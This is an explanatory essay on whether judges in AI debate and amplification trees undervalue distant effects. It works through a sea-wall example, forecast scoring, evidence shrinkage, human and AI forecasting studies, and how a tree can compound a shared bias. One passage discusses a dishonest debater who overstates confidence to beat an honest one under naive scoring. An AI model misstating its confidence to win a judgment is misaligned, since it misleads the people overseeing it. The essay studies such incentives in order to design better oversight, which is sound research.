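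The judge could safely look at walls built decades ago, because neither debater can change how they turned out. The judge could also score debaters on their earlier forecasts. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes formal debates in which agents with better records have more influence on the group's forecast. It measures their records with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 and a 60 percent forecast scores 0.16. However, most of the forecasts in anyone's record would be about the near future, and skill at predicting next year's floods may not carry over to predicting floods in year 50.

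Even when results arrive, the judge can't simply reward whoever was closer. Barnes and Christiano consider an event with a true probability of 98 percent. In 98 cases out of 100, a dishonest debater who says 99.99 percent will look better than an honest one who says 98 percent. They therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Over 100 cases, the dishonest debater would gain about 2 points on the honest one from the 98 ordinary results and lose about 10.6 on the two surprises. This scoring protects against overconfidence only if the debates continue long enough for the surprises to occur.

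For some long-range disputes, an early sign could take the place of the pixel. If one side expects construction behind the wall to begin within three years and the other doesn't, the city could protect the shore temporarily and count building permits before deciding. The debaters would have a reason to influence that count, but only for three years, and the city could audit it. This doesn't work if both sides predict the same first twenty years and disagree only about what follows.

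## Whether judges themselves favor the near term

Debates, one-step training and trees of helpers all leave a judge to decide how much year 50 should count. The judge may give late effects little weight for three reasons. An impatient judge believes the forecast of a loss of 300 but minds the loss less because it comes late. An uncertain judge would mind the loss just as much in year 50 as in year 1 but doubts the forecast. An inattentive judge never thinks of the loss.

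All three may choose the sea wall, so the choice alone doesn't show why a judge made it, but simple tests can. Mentioning that people will build behind the wall may change the inattentive judge's mind. The uncertain judge would need better evidence that the loss will happen. The impatient judge already accepts the forecast, so neither the reminder nor the evidence would make a difference.

### How uncertainty can favor the wall

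In the original sea wall example, the late effects of −300 for the wall and +200 for moving the district already allowed for uncertainty. Suppose instead that they are raw estimates from a coastal study, and the judge has to decide how far to trust them. Before reading the study, the judge expects a late effect of zero from either plan, with a standard deviation of 100. The study's errors have a standard deviation of 150. If both follow a normal distribution, the judge's best estimate is the study's figure multiplied by

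100² / (100² + 150²) = 10,000 / 32,500 ≈ 0.3077

The loss of 300 shrinks to 92.3 and the gain of 200 to 61.5. The wall then scores 100 − 92.3 = 7.7 and moving scores −60 + 61.5 = 1.5, so this judge narrowly favors the wall despite having no time preference.

The caution is reasonable because error probably accounts for part of an estimate as extreme as −300. Under these assumptions, when a study estimates −300, the true effect averages only −92. A judge who took every study at face value would typically be off by 150, and one who ignored the studies would be off by 100. Shrinking the estimates reduces the typical error to about 83.

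Better forecasting changes the decision. If the study's error falls to 100, the weight rises to 0.5, and moving wins 40 to −50. The decision switches at an error of about 146, so a small improvement would be enough here. Averaging four studies with independent errors of 150 would also change the decision, because the average has an error of 75, which gives the late effects a weight of 0.64.

A thousand copies of a judge who have all read the same study don't improve the estimate, because they share the study's error, so the right weight is still 0.31. If the person at the top mistakes their agreement for a thousand independent studies, the apparent error falls to about 5 and the weight rises to almost 1. The city would then move the district, but with far more confidence than the evidence supports.

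The score also depends heavily on what the judge expected before reading the study. Suppose the records of older walls show an average late loss of 200. A judge who starts from that figure and reads the same study would estimate a loss of 231, and the wall would score −131. Uncertainty moves a judge's estimate toward what the judge already expected, so it favors the near term only if the judge expected little to happen later. Planners can easily make that assumption by leaving the later years of a table blank. Checking what happened in other cities is a good remedy, and a tree of people has plenty of time to do it.

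Whether such a judge is biased depends on the standard. With ample information, the same judge would choose to move the district, so the verdict falls short of that standard. But given only this study and no records, any other weight would make the judge's estimates worse on average.

### Hurried choices

According to premise 2, people who think briefly drop long-run considerations first. In *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory* (2003), Hinson, Jameson and Whitney had people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. People chose the immediate money more often when they also had to do a memory task.

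Franco-Watkins, Pashler and Rickard reanalyzed one of these experiments in *Does Working Memory Load Lead to Greater Impulsivity?* (2006). They concluded that the memory task had made people's choices more random, and that this could explain the result without any change in patience.

Random choices can look like impatience. Suppose someone normally picks the later sum 80 percent of the time. If distraction makes 40 percent of their choices random, they will pick it 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 percent of the time, even though their preferences have not changed. With the same distraction, someone who normally picks the later sum 20 percent of the time would pick it 32 percent of the time and seem to have become more patient.

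This difference matters for a tree because a majority vote can correct independent mistakes but not an impatience that all the voters share. It may not correct the mistakes of identical AI models either, since they may all make the same ones.

These experiments offer only weak support for premise 2. They concern small personal choices in which the experimenter states the later reward, so participants don't have to think of it themselves. A planner with fifteen minutes has to think of the loss in year 50 before deciding how much weight to give it.

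### Forecasts over 25 years

The weight an uncertain judge should give to year 50 depends on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Few good records of their accuracy exist. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions. The forecasters included specialists in the topic and well-educated generalists. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

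The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better). The "known frequency" rows show the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Forecasters could not have known that share in advance.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
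| Nuclear status, known frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, known frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were still quite informative 25 years out. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't. On borders, expertise made no difference, and error grew about 2.5 times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons. By year 25, the border forecasts were only about 12 percent better than simply predicting the known frequency.

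The specialists spent only about a minute on each country. This is encouraging for a tree of people who each think briefly, since someone who has studied a subject for years can apply that knowledge quickly. It is weaker evidence about people who have to learn the subject within their time limit.

The hurry may also have done some harm. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10 percent, and the researchers told them to answer zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all their answers were zero. Anyone who rounded this way would overlook nearly all small risks, even if there were many of them.

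Another forecasting error more closely resembles a near-term bias. If a country has a 20 percent chance of changing its status in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Forecasters who gave a five-year probability of at least 10 percent usually raised it by too little for the longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the forecasters anchored on their first answer. A planner with the same habit would underestimate the chance that a wall eventually fails, even with a correct estimate for the first five years.

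But the forecasters did not always underestimate change in later years. Their 25-year forecasts were on average 6 percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders.

Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. There, a simple average also slightly outperformed a more complex method for combining people's separate information. Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that the forecasters' disagreements were mostly noise. A tree could get the same benefit from people who make different mistakes, but would get less from copies of one person.

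The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also describe the questions as easy and the period as calm. Sea levels and housing change slowly too, so coastal planning may be one of the more predictable subjects. A city would still need evidence of that before trusting its specialists' forecasts for year 50, and these forecasts cover only half that span.

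### Speaking for people who are not there

Even a judge who can perfectly forecast a decision's effects may not care about the people affected. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested this with a game for groups of three students. The first group chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. Each of the 12 chains had five groups that made decisions.

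In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, though this person still received a share of the present group's money. Groups with such a representative chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60 percent), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28 percent) for groups without one.

The speaker also seems to have influenced the others. Just before the decision, 54 percent of the ordinary members in groups with a speaker favored the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of people in groups without one. The effect was clearest in groups where at least one member scored as less concerned with other people's outcomes. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a speaker chose the sustainable option, and none of the nine without one did. When all three members cared about others, the speaker made no clear difference.

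No one had to forecast anything, because everyone could see exactly how each choice would affect later groups. Time preference also mattered little, since the next group was sitting in a waiting room. The speaker must have changed how much people thought about the later groups or cared about them. A speaker for the residents of year 50 might therefore help a judge who is inattentive or selfish, but would give an uncertain judge no new evidence.

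The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The effect may also have faded over time. Among the first groups in each chain, 5 of 7 with a speaker chose the sustainable option, compared with 1 of 5 without. Among the fifth groups, 2 of 7 with a speaker chose it, compared with 3 of 5 without. The samples are too small to confirm that the effect faded, but a method meant to protect the distant future would have to keep working in later groups.

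Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) repeated the experiment in Bangladesh and Nepal. A speaker led to more sustainable choices in rural communities but had no detectable effect in cities.

The same research program, Future Design, has also used the idea for real planning. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes a project in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Some residents planned for 2060 as themselves, while others imagined that they had traveled to 2060 without aging. The present-day groups mostly extended existing policies, while the future groups were more willing to take on difficult problems. When the two sides met, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the future groups. This shows that the exercise changed the plan, but it will take decades to find out whether the plan is better as a result.

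Discussion without a speaker has mixed effects. Kamijo and colleagues cite research that found groups tend to be more self-interested than individuals. But Sanders (2012) reports that citizens from across the European Union who deliberated for three days became more supportive of environmental policy than a comparison group. Barabas (2004) reports that support for taxing more of people's earnings rose from 60 to 72 percent after a forum in Arizona on the finances of Social Security, the American public pension system. Participants in both events also received information, which may explain part of the change.

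Niemeyer and Jennstål (2016) describe several attempts to make deliberation more future-oriented that had little effect. They blame short meetings, voting and a lack of different perspectives, among other things. A tree built from copies of one person, each with a few minutes to think, would have at least two of these problems: too little time and a lack of different perspectives.

### AI judges

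Many of the judges in amplification and debate may be AI models. In an early test of whether such models favor the near term, Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between earlier and later rewards (*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, 2024). Both models chose earlier rewards more often than people do. They chose later rewards more often when asked in languages that mark the future tense weakly, such as German and Mandarin.

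These models are several generations old, so their discount rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of language is still worth checking for, because it suggests that a model may have no single time preference. Two nodes running the same model could weigh year 50 differently because their questions are worded differently. A good test would also state that the later reward is certain, because otherwise a model that doubts the reward will arrive will look impatient.

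AI forecasting has improved rapidly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

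A direct comparison on Metaculus was just as close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

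Adding more forecasters made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. A tree that weights every node equally could have the same problem if most of its nodes are weak.

All these questions resolved within months. One from an earlier round was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a single quarter. The results therefore show that AI can supply good forecasts for the early years of a coastal plan, but they don't show how large its errors are in year 50. More skilled forecasters can see further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, a fivefold improvement that adds only eight months.

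Developers can also give a bot only the information available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened next. This doesn't work for a fifty-year forecast, because current models have already learned about the past fifty years from their training data.

Judging which research is worth doing is closer to long-range planning, because the benefits are often slow to appear. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by an AI model. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. *TASTE* estimates that human experts would pick the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, picked it 60 percent of the time.

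With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of tests, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. A reader of the *TASTE* post asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models apparently could not. The test also measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to the most useful results. A low score could therefore reflect different priorities as well as poor foresight.

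*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with human papers from 2026. The models covered the same topics as the human papers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models were probably not finding good ideas that people had missed.

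### What a tree does to a shared bias

Amplification can leave a bias unchanged, weaken it or strengthen it, depending on what the nodes pass to one another. If every node has the same steep discount rate and the tree applies it once, the result discounts the future as steeply as any one node would.

The bias grows if the tree applies the same correction twice. For the better coastal study, which has an error of 100, the right weight on late effects is 0.5. A node reads the study, halves its figures for late effects, and reports a loss of 150 for the wall and a gain of 100 for moving. The node above treats these as raw estimates and halves them again, which reduces the weight on late effects to 0.25. The wall then wins by 25 to −10, although each node reasoned correctly about the figures it received.

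Discounting can go wrong in the same way. If two levels of the tree both discount at 5 percent a year, an effect in year 50 keeps less than 1 percent of its value, instead of the roughly 9 percent it would keep if only one level discounted.

To prevent this, nodes could report the raw estimate, its likely error and the year separately, and leave the weighting to the person at the top. That person could then see whether late effects count for little because of doubt or impatience. The nodes could also cite the study behind each estimate, so that nobody counts the same evidence many times.

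The tree can weaken a bias if it adds something the individual node lacked. More independent evidence helps with uncertainty, and a list of questions about later decades helps with inattention. A node assigned to speak for the residents of year 50 might also help, and would take little time, since the groups in the yen game talked for only about six minutes when they had a speaker. But that speaker knew exactly what later groups stood to lose, whereas a speaker in the tree would have only the coastal study. If it persuaded the judge to give full weight to an estimate that deserved a weight of 0.31, the judge would overweight the distant future.

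Developers could check which of these is happening by giving a single node and a whole tree the same decision, with the same estimates and error margins. They could then vary the size of the late effects to find how much weight each gives to year 50. If the single node's weight is 0.5 and the tree's is 0.25, the extra tilt toward the near term comes from how the tree combines its answers. If both give 0.25 when the evidence supports 0.5, the judge is the source of the problem, and a larger tree of the same judges is unlikely to fix it.
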